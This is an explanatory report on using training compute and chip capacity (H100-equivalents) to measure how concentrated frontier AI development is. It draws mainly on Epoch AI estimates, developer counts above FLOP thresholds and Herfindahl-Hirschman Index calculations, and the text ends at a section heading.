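# Training Compute as a Measure of Concentration Among Frontier AI Developers

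## What does it mean to measure concentration by training compute?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train one AI model. Analysts use it to estimate how concentrated AI development is, that is, how many organisations could build a leading system and how unequal those organisations are. Training a leading model from scratch takes a great deal of computing power, so the number of organisations with enough of it puts a rough upper limit on how many could build one. Some of them may still lack the researchers, data or methods to succeed. Counting the companies that sell AI products would not give the same information, because many of them use a model that another company trained.

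Developers rarely disclose how much computing power they have. Most of the figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind individual models and companies.

### FLOP, training runs and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used in a training run. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. During the run, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit the training data.

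Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a 21 followed by 24 zeros, to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI developers use, performs at most 1,979 trillion operations per second at low (8-bit) precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that speed, one H100 would need about 336 years to match GPT-4's total, and 10,000 would need about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips do not sustain their maximum speed and developers often train at higher precision. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) estimated that a run above 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars on the hardware of the time, and that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions.

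A fixed compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, that an analyst or a law uses as a dividing line. The EU's AI Act, for example, places additional requirements on models above 10^25 FLOP. A fixed threshold soon falls far below the largest training runs. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold roughly every year and a half. (Epoch AI calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or users, cost over a million dollars to develop or mattered historically.) An analyst can instead use a frontier-relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest run so far, which rises as models grow. The choice affects how concentrated the field appears, because the number of developers above a fixed threshold can grow while the number keeping up with the leader shrinks.

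### Why analysts chose compute

A model depends on data, talent, algorithms and computing power ("compute"), and in principle one could measure the concentration of any of these. Compute is the easiest to work with. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for using it to regulate AI, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* lists four properties that support this argument: compute is detectable, because a large training run needs buildings full of chips that are hard to hide; excludable, because an owner can keep others from using those chips; quantifiable, because anyone with the right records can count them; and produced by a highly concentrated supply chain.

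Most of the properties that make a resource easy to regulate also make it easy to measure. Excludability is especially important for measuring concentration, because a share of a total only means something if one party's portion is unavailable to everyone else. A chip in use for one company's training run can't serve another's, whereas every developer can use a published algorithm at once, so nobody holds 40 percent of it.

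The supply of chips is also limited, and developers cannot easily get around the limit. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) measures concentration at each step of the AI supply chain. It reports that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins chips to their memory, and three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory.

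*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that the cost of chips, networking, data centres, electricity and repeated experiments favours firms that can pay from their own funds or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. The paper also describes a loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. If the loop is strong, a lead in compute today makes a lead tomorrow more likely, which is a good reason to track compute. But the loop depends on more compute leading to better models, and how closely the two are related is an empirical question.

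### Spending on one model, capacity in use, capacity owned

People use "compute" to mean at least three different quantities, and a firm can rank high on one and low on another. Epoch AI keeps a separate dataset for each.

| Quantity | What it measures | Unit | Epoch AI dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic spent on training one model | FLOP | AI Models |
| Compute use | Capacity a developer has for research, training and serving its models, owned or rented | H100e | AI Chip Users |
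| Compute ownership | Capacity a firm owns, whoever uses it | H100e | AI Chip Owners |

Training compute is a total amount of arithmetic, while the other two measures are capacities, meaning how much arithmetic a stock of chips can do per second. Since companies use different chips, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. This theoretical capacity doesn't account for how well the chips are connected to each other or how much of the time they sit idle.

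Epoch AI's AI Models dataset covers more than 3,600 models, going back to 1950. Where a developer has published its training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise it estimates compute from the model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run. It labels each record by how far off it might be, within a factor of 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 30 for "Speculative". The true value for a Speculative entry of 10^25 FLOP could therefore be anywhere from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so it can be unclear which side of a threshold a model falls on.

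Epoch AI launched the newer AI Chip Users explorer in September 2026 with estimates for five American developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Epoch AI discusses cases where it is unclear which chips to count as used by a developer. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and including or excluding those chips could change the developer's estimated total by 10 to 25 percent. At Google and Meta, it is hard to separate the AI lab's use from that of the rest of the business, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

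Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* instead counts rented chips toward the cloud company that owns them, not the developer that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so this method credits them with very few. Epoch AI reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, yet Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have no lab among the developers in *AI Chip Users*. Owning chips also doesn't mean that a company's own lab gets to use them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* leaves it unclear whether the frontier labs at Google and Meta use even half of their parent companies' capacity. Ownership matters instead for determining which companies could cut off others' access to compute.

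A developer's largest training run can be far smaller than its capacity would allow. Epoch AI notes that a lab with a million H100 equivalents (H100e) could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time, but labs also use their chips for other work. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and in 2025 about half of all its compute went to serving users. Training a very large model shows that a developer can do so, but a developer with a large fleet and no such model may simply have chosen to use its chips for something else. Overall compute use is therefore arguably a better guide to who could build a leading system than training compute, which records who has already built one.

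### Turning shares into one number

Once the quantity is settled, there are several ways to summarise how unevenly developers hold it. The simplest is to count them: how many organisations have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, for instance. Another is the combined share of the top few, such as the top three. Economists also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

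HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. If one firm has a 100% share, the HHI is 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, meaning the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. Akimitsu credits this interpretation to the economist Morris Adelman, who proposed it in 1969.

Suppose four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the compute. The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, and the effective number is 10,000 / 3,000, or about 3.3. If the shares are instead 70, 10, 10 and 10, the two simpler measures don't change, because there are still four developers and the top three still hold 90 percent. But the HHI rises to 5,200 and the effective number falls to about 1.9.

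Adding a very small developer barely changes the index. If a fifth developer with a 1 percent share joins the original four, and their shares shrink in proportion, the count rises from four to five but the effective number rises only from 3.3 to 3.4. This suits the study of market power, where a firm with 1 percent hardly matters. But if the question is how many organisations would have to agree to a safety rule, that firm may matter as much as the largest, provided it can build a dangerous system.

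The HHI also depends on what quantity the shares measure. Akimitsu reports an index of around 490 for the developers of frontier models in 2025, equivalent to about twenty equal firms, but the underlying data are counts of models released. A developer that releases ten modest models in a year counts for more in this index than a developer that puts all its compute into one huge model. The index is therefore a poor guide to who holds the compute, though it is a fair description of who releases models.

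### The 1,800 line

The usual threshold for a high HHI comes from American merger law. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) call a market highly concentrated when its index exceeds 1,800. Under *Guideline 1* of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, a merger that leaves a market above that level and raises the index by more than 100 points is presumed to harm competition, though the companies can try to rebut that presumption. In the example above, a merger of the 20 percent and 10 percent developers would add 400 points.

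The Department of Justice set the HHI threshold at 1,800 in 1982. It and the FTC raised the threshold to 2,500 in 2010, then returned it to 1,800 in their 2023 guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A market of five equal firms has an HHI of 2,000, so it would have been below the threshold in 2015 and above it in 2024 even if nothing in the market had changed. The FTC announced in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treats them as current in the third quarter of 2026.

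The agencies set the 1,800 threshold for markets. To apply it, an analyst first defines a relevant market, in which customers choose between competing products, and then calculates each firm's share of it. The guidelines define "products" broadly as anything that firms trade, including access to assets, so the rental of AI chips could well form a market. The FLOP that a developer uses to train its own model do not form one, because nobody buys or sells them. Two developers with equal compute may have very unequal sales. Even in a properly defined market, the index is only a first indication, and Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient firms are winning customers. An HHI of 2,500 for compute therefore has no legal meaning, and the 1,800 threshold is at best a familiar reference point.

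AI Chip Users covers five developers, and five equal shares already give an index of 2,000. Any index computed from those five alone will therefore be above 1,800, even if their shares are equal, because the total leaves out every other developer. Where shares are hard to measure, the Department of Justice's guidelines allow the agencies to count the significant competitors instead, which suits this subject rather well.

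### Why a count of "frontier" models does not help

Epoch AI also labels some models "frontier", which makes them a natural group to count. According to its dataset page as of October 2026, a model gets the label if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. In July 2026 the cutoff on that page was still the top ten, so lists from different months may follow different rules.

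With either number, the count of models doesn't measure concentration. Suppose one company trains five models in a row, each larger than anything before it. All five earn the label, but they would also earn it if five different companies had trained them in the same order, even though the first case has a single leader and the second has five developers taking turns. The yearly count rises and falls with how often developers release very large models. A fixed compute threshold avoids this problem because any number of models can pass it, but one company could still account for ten of them. Finding out how many organisations can build at that scale requires counting the developers behind the models.

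## How many developers have trained a model above a compute threshold?

By mid-2025, twelve developers had each trained at least one model with 10^25 FLOP or more. This count comes from Epoch AI's list of 33 publicly disclosed models. Epoch AI counts models, not developers, so the developer totals, shares and HHI values were calculated from the list and are not Epoch AI's own results. Only two developers had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP or more, the next threshold up that regulators have used, and a better compute estimate for one model would raise that count to three.

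In November 2026 the list still ended with models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and the video generator Veo 3. But Epoch AI gives a reason for including each model, so readers can check how certain the count of twelve is.

### How Epoch AI found the models

Epoch AI looked for candidates among leading labs' recent releases, the top scorers on benchmarks, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model files. It reviewed all recent releases from seven companies it knew had enough chips for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI), NVIDIA and ByteDance. It checked other developers more briefly. Microsoft is the only one of the seven without a model on the list, though it is one of the largest owners of AI chips.

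Epoch AI used benchmark scores to look for developers it might have overlooked. It already knew of three models at or above 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. Any model that at least matched the lowest score among those three on a common benchmark became a candidate. Epoch AI also searched two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models, where it set a slightly lower bar and examined every model that scored above those known to be just under the threshold.

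This filter doesn't work for video generators, because they have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI instead compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2, and both companies had more computing power available, so Epoch AI concluded that both models probably passed the threshold.

An earlier search shows how easily a developer can go unnoticed. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) looked for models above the much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, using web searches in fifteen languages besides English. Chinese searches for phrases such as "trillion parameter" turned up many large models the researchers had not known about. They also pointed out that a lab can train a large model without announcing it, and that they could not tell how often this happens.

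### Which models count separately

Epoch AI gives a model and all its fine-tuned versions a single entry. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further to adjust its behaviour, which anyone can do to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B after downloading it. Epoch AI uses a single entry because discussions about the EU AI Act suggested that regulators would not treat a fine-tuned version as a new model unless the changes significantly altered its risks. The rule also makes sense for measuring concentration, because a startup that adapts Llama relies on Meta's training run and has not shown that it could train such a model from scratch.

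Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are harder to classify. OpenAI's o1 and o3 have their own entries, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which is also on the list. In an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed training the o-series took between 1 and 30 percent as much compute as training the underlying models. According to Epoch AI's methods documentation, *Estimation*, the compute recorded for a model includes that of any base model it builds on. If GPT-4o was the base, most of the compute recorded for o1 was already counted for GPT-4o.

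Epoch AI believes another 22 models fall below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out that they exceed it. For some, Epoch's estimated range crosses the threshold. For others, Epoch has too little information to make an estimate, but the model ranks highly and its developer has enough chips to have trained it above the threshold. If all 22 were above the threshold, the list would grow to 55 models. The number of developers would grow by less, because some of the 22 come from developers already on the list. For example, the 22 include the video generators Seedance and Kling. Seedance's developer, ByteDance, is already on the list, but Kling's developer, Kuaishou, would be new.

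### How a model gets a FLOP figure

The best evidence is a statement from the developer, but Inflection-2 is the only model on the list whose figure comes from its developer's announcement. Even a developer's statement can leave the figure uncertain. Inflection said that its next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40 percent as much compute as GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so Epoch AI applied that percentage to its own estimate for GPT-4 and got 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. It then raised the figure to 10^25 FLOP, reasoning that a model that outperformed Inflection-2 had probably used at least as much compute.

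When the developer gives no figure, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations. For most language models this takes a short formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six. If the developer goes through the data more than once, each pass counts. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count.

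Epoch AI can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, the chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. OpenAI reported that ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI assumed that the run achieved 30 percent of this, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically achieve between 30 and 50 percent, so a wrong guess about this share alone does not change the estimate much. Developers often keep the number of chips and the length of the run secret too, which is a bigger problem. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports for both.

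Training cost is a weaker guide to compute. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. That money could have bought from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on what Anthropic paid per chip-hour and how efficiently it used the chips. Epoch AI's estimate was 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimated Mistral Large's compute from its training cost and a cloud provider's prices.

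If none of this information is available, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, a method it calls imputation. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute it knows. It uses each curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would normally have needed, then takes the median estimate across all the benchmarks. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It does not apply the method to reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering.

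### How accurate is imputation?

Epoch AI tested imputation on models whose training compute was known, estimating each model's compute from its benchmark scores and comparing the estimate with the true figure. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2 was close, at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP against a true value of 3.0 × 10^24, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 against a true value of 1.0 × 10^24. The method overestimates the compute of unusually efficient models because they get high scores for the compute they use, which may explain the error for DeepSeek-V2.

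An average error of 2.2 can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold and change the count, even though it is small for quantities that range over many powers of ten. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but imputation put it at 1.5 × 10^25. Alibaba would probably have been listed as a thirteenth developer if it had kept the model's size and training data secret. Imputation also put a model in the Llama 3 family above the threshold, at 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the true 6.3 × 10^24. In total, two of the seven tests put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, both times above it.

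For seven of the 25 models with a FLOP figure, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure appears to depend mainly on imputation. Not all of their developers need an imputed figure to pass 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic, for example, would pass it based on the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone.

The other eight models have no figure. Four are OpenAI's (GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora) and four are Google's (Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3). Epoch AI included them because they perform well and because both companies have enough chips to train at that scale. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a particular model passed the threshold, but it is slightly circular as evidence of concentration, because an equally strong model from a company with few chips may be left off the list. Epoch AI left out image generators such as Recraft V3, which was near the top of the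 leaderboards, partly because their developers seemed to lack the resources. The range of possible values can also be very wide. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI put Sora Turbo, the version OpenAI released to the public, between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP.

### From 33 models to twelve developers

Sorting the models by developer gives the following totals. The last two columns cover only the 25 models with a figure.

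| Developer | Models | Models with a figure | Total compute (10^25 FLOP) | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 4 | 14.5 | 12% |
| Google | 6 | 2 | 6.6 | 5% |
| Anthropic | 5 | 5 | 28.6 | 23% |
| xAI | 2 | 2 | 49.0 | 39% |
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 9.0 | 7% |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | 2 | 4.8 | 4% |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 3% |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2% |
| ByteDance | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2% |
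| NVIDIA | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1% |
| Aramco | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1% |
| Huawei | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1% |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. If every model counts equally, the HHI is about 1,370, equivalent to 7.3 equal-sized developers. Weighting each model by its training compute raises the HHI to about 2,300, equivalent to 4.3 equal-sized developers, and gives xAI the largest share, 39 percent.

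xAI ranks first because of Grok-3, which at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP accounts for 37 percent of all the compute in the table, so its rank does not show that it led the field. Without that model, xAI would drop to seventh place, with 4 percent, and the HHI would fall to about 1,980. Leaving out Claude Opus 4 as well would lower the HHI to about 1,450, so these two training runs account for most of the apparent concentration.

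Google's 5 percent is no more meaningful. Only its two oldest language models on the list, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, have figures, so everything it trained later counts as zero, which is certainly wrong. If we arbitrarily assume that each of the eight models without a figure used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Google's share rises to 16 percent and OpenAI's to 21 percent, while xAI's falls to 30 percent. The HHI is then about 1,950.

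Adding up compute over more than two years also favours whoever trained a large model most recently. GPT-4 was far ahead of its competitors when OpenAI released it in March 2023, yet it contributes less than 2 percent of the total because later training runs were much larger. Comparing one year at a time would be fairer, but most years would then have only a handful of models with a compute figure.

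The count of twelve does not depend on these weights, but it has a problem of its own, which is that it can never go down. Inflection AI is still one of the twelve, although most of its staff moved to Microsoft in 2024. The count also depends heavily on the exact threshold:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models with a figure at or above it | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | 25 | 12 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | 8 |
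| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 × 10^26 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling the threshold removes a third of the twelve developers. Inflection, Aramco and Huawei have no model above 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so correcting an error of 10 or 20 percent could put any of them below the threshold, and the estimates are rarely that precise. Five developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) have a model above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and only these five have a model within a factor of ten of Grok-3, the largest run. A frontier-relative threshold of a tenth of the largest run would therefore have counted five developers in mid-2025 rather than twelve.

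### Who has passed 10^26 FLOP?

Only two models on Epoch AI's list have a figure above 10^26 FLOP. One is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The other is Claude Opus 4, whose figure of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative. Epoch AI reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might be comparable to Grok-3 or GPT-4.5. It judged that Anthropic had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that starts below the threshold.

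*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cited Epoch AI's data for April 2025 as showing about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. It projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the lower threshold by the end of 2028. One of the two models above 10^26 FLOP must have been Grok-3. Anthropic did not release Claude Opus 4 until May, so the other was most likely GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025 and has the next-highest figure on the list. That figure is now only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so if GPT-4.5 was the second model, Epoch AI must have lowered its estimate since.

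The lower figure may well be wrong. The list groups GPT-4.5 with the models whose compute Epoch AI imputed from benchmark scores, but in its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI said that it had better evidence about the chips and the length of the run than about the FLOP. It estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, half its 8-bit speed. If the chips achieved 30 to 50 percent of the 16-bit speed, the run would have used between 9 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP, with a middle value of about 2.6 × 10^26. Even the lowest of these figures, which assumes the fewest chips, the shortest run and the lowest utilization, is well above 6.4 × 10^25. Some of the chips may have sat idle or done other work for part of that time, but it is still more likely than not that OpenAI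 passed 10^26 FLOP.

On that view, the developers above 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025 were xAI, probably OpenAI, and possibly Anthropic. Google might also belong there, since Gemini 2.5 Pro has no compute figure. The total reveals little by itself. It was two both in April 2025 and on the later list, but the second developer seems to have changed from OpenAI to Anthropic, partly because of a revised estimate.

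Raising the GPT-4.5 estimate to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP would also increase OpenAI's share at the 10^25 threshold from 12 to 24 percent, putting it ahead of Anthropic. The HHI would fall only slightly, from about 2,300 to 2,200. The index is less sensitive to this kind of error than the ranking is, because it does not depend on which developer holds which share.

### What is missing since mid-2025

A newer count would have to include the leading models of late 2025 and 2026, but there is little information about the training compute of most of them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but does not count the models above any threshold. The short analyses that Epoch AI added to its *Data Insights* page between mid-September and mid-November 2026 do not include such a count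 either.

The underlying AI Models database is more current. Epoch AI aims to add major models within about two weeks of their release. But a model can be in the database without a compute estimate, in which case Epoch AI's charts can't show it.

There is good reason to think that few of the leading closed models of 2026, those whose developers keep the parameters private, have an estimate. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025. If the fivefold yearly growth had continued, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either nobody trained a larger model in all that time, or the developers who did so revealed too little for Epoch AI to estimate it. The second explanation is much more plausible given how many chips the leading developers had added. (The summary that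 names Grok 4 is not entirely up to date, however. It gives the largest AI data centre as one with about 700,000 H100e, while the November dashboard lists one with 1.5 million.)

The gap is large enough to include the most capable models. Between November 2025 and June 2026, six models in a row set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They were Gemini 3 Pro, four versions of GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. None of them is on the 10^25 list. These records don't mean that each model used more compute than the one before it. Epoch AI estimated, for example, that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it had put more effort into the later stages of training and could not yet scale those up to the same size.

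Adding these six models would leave the count at 10^25 FLOP unchanged, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already among the twelve. The count would change only if a new developer had passed the threshold, which is easiest to establish for companies that publish their models' parameters and training data. The count of twelve is probably too low by now, but not because the leaders are secretive. Secrecy has a far greater effect on the compute shares and the count at 10^26, where every unknown figure belongs to a developer that could plausibly come first.

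Undisclosed training compute was already a problem in 2024, when Rahman and colleagues found 81 models with confirmed compute above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might have exceeded it but whose developers had not published enough detail. When they included the unconfirmed models, Anthropic and Alibaba moved up the ranking of developers. The missing data were unevenly spread across developers, so a ranking based only on confirmed figures had put those that disclosed least at a disadvantage.

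### Why counting models equally makes the field look dispersed

Akimitsu's developer HHI of around 490 for 2025 also uses Epoch AI's data, but it is far below both the 1,370 and the 2,300 from the 10^25 list. One reason is that Akimitsu counts 164 "frontier models" for 2025 alone, five times as many as Epoch AI's list has for more than two years. Few of these 164 models could have met even Epoch AI's older top-ten rule for a frontier model, so most must be considerably smaller than the leading ones.

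The other reason is that each model counts as one, however much compute it used. On the 10^25 list, Grok-3 used 46 times as much compute as Inflection-2. For the 25 models with a compute figure, the HHI is about 1,100 when models are weighted equally and about 2,300 when they are weighted by compute.

Small models widen the gap further. If twenty more developers each released one model of 10^24 FLOP, they would add less than 2 percent to the total compute, and the compute-weighted HHI would fall from about 2,340 to 2,260. The equally weighted HHI would fall from about 1,100 to 440, close to Akimitsu's figure, even though nothing had changed among the developers of the largest models. An index of 490 is consistent with a field in which many organisations release models and only a few can afford the largest training runs.

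Akimitsu also groups the models by country, which raises the HHI to 5,539. Part of the increase is automatic. Combining several developers into one country can only raise the index, because the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares. The two figures also come from different years. The country index covers the first seven months of 2026, when the sample had just 23 models, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. In 2025, the year of the developer index, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models (48 percent) and American ones released 68 (41 percent), which implies a country index of between 4,000 and 4,200.

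By Akimitsu's count, China was slightly ahead of the United States in 2025, but the United States is far ahead on the 10^25 list. Seven of the list's twelve developers are American (counting Google DeepMind as part of Google). They trained 26 of the 33 models and account for about 90 percent of the estimated compute, against 7 percent for the three Chinese developers. The two counts cover different periods, since the list begins in 2023, but much of the contrast comes from the many models that Chinese developers have released below 10^25 FLOP.

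Weighting by compute has its own bias between countries. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the training compute of Epoch AI's notable models by country and year, and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. It leaves out models without a compute estimate, so an American developer that reveals nothing may count for zero, while a Chinese developer that publishes its model's parameters and training data counts in full. The American share for 2026 is therefore likely to be too low.

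## What share of computing power does each frontier developer have?

According to estimates from Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, OpenAI probably used more computing power than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, with a capacity of about 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e), although Google DeepMind may have used more. These estimates don't depend on developers disclosing details of particular models, so they include recent work at OpenAI and Google that is missing from the compute totals for models above 10^25 FLOP.

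| Developer | Dec 2024, median (H100e) | Dec 2025, median (H100e) | Dec 2025, 90% interval (H100e) | Share of the five, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
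| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that their order is close to a guess. The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic also overlap, but Epoch AI is much more confident that Anthropic was well behind. One reason is that both estimates rely on similar assumptions about how much computing power a chip provides per watt, so an error in those assumptions would move both estimates in the same direction. Another is that OpenAI had raised about 50 percent more money than Anthropic in 2025.

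These figures are now almost a year old. On 25 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page still listed AI Chip Users as last updated on 9 September.

### From gigawatts to chips

The evidence is best for OpenAI, the only one of the five to have published its capacity over several years. It reported that the data centres it used had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI had to work out how many chips that much power could run.

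Epoch AI first had to decide whether OpenAI's power figure covered only its computers or also cooling and other data centre equipment. It puts a 90 percent probability on the figure covering only the computers. If the figure covered the whole facility, the computers received less power, and the estimate for 2025 would fall to just over a million H100e. Epoch AI's median for the computers alone is 1.95 GW, which allows for this possibility, for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's figure.

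Epoch AI then estimates which chips OpenAI had. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for delivery and installation. The mix matters because newer chips do more computation with the same power. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt can run about 690 H100s. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but can perform 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e.

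Applying this to OpenAI's mix of older and newer chips gives 1.74 million H100e, or about 900 per megawatt. The estimate for 2023 is 103,000 H100e, or about 500 per megawatt. Because each megawatt supported more computing power, OpenAI's total could grow 17-fold in two years while its electrical power grew less than tenfold.

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. From this figure and typical rental prices, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, very close to the estimate based on power. The estimates for 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power, but their intervals overlap.

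Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity. OpenAI had an interest in understating its rival's capacity, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips, which provide about 980.

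Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42 percent as much as OpenAI, whereas 1.4 GW would be 74 percent of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. A total above a million H100e still seems likely, because a single Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 470,000. Anthropic's S-1, its 2026 IPO prospectus, doesn't settle the matter because it gives no figures in gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

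SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has disclosed a lot about both. Epoch AI counts 554,000 H100e there and adds about 61,000 for other sites and rented capacity. (Its methodology page gives a slightly higher median of 635,000.)

### How much do Google and Meta give their own labs?

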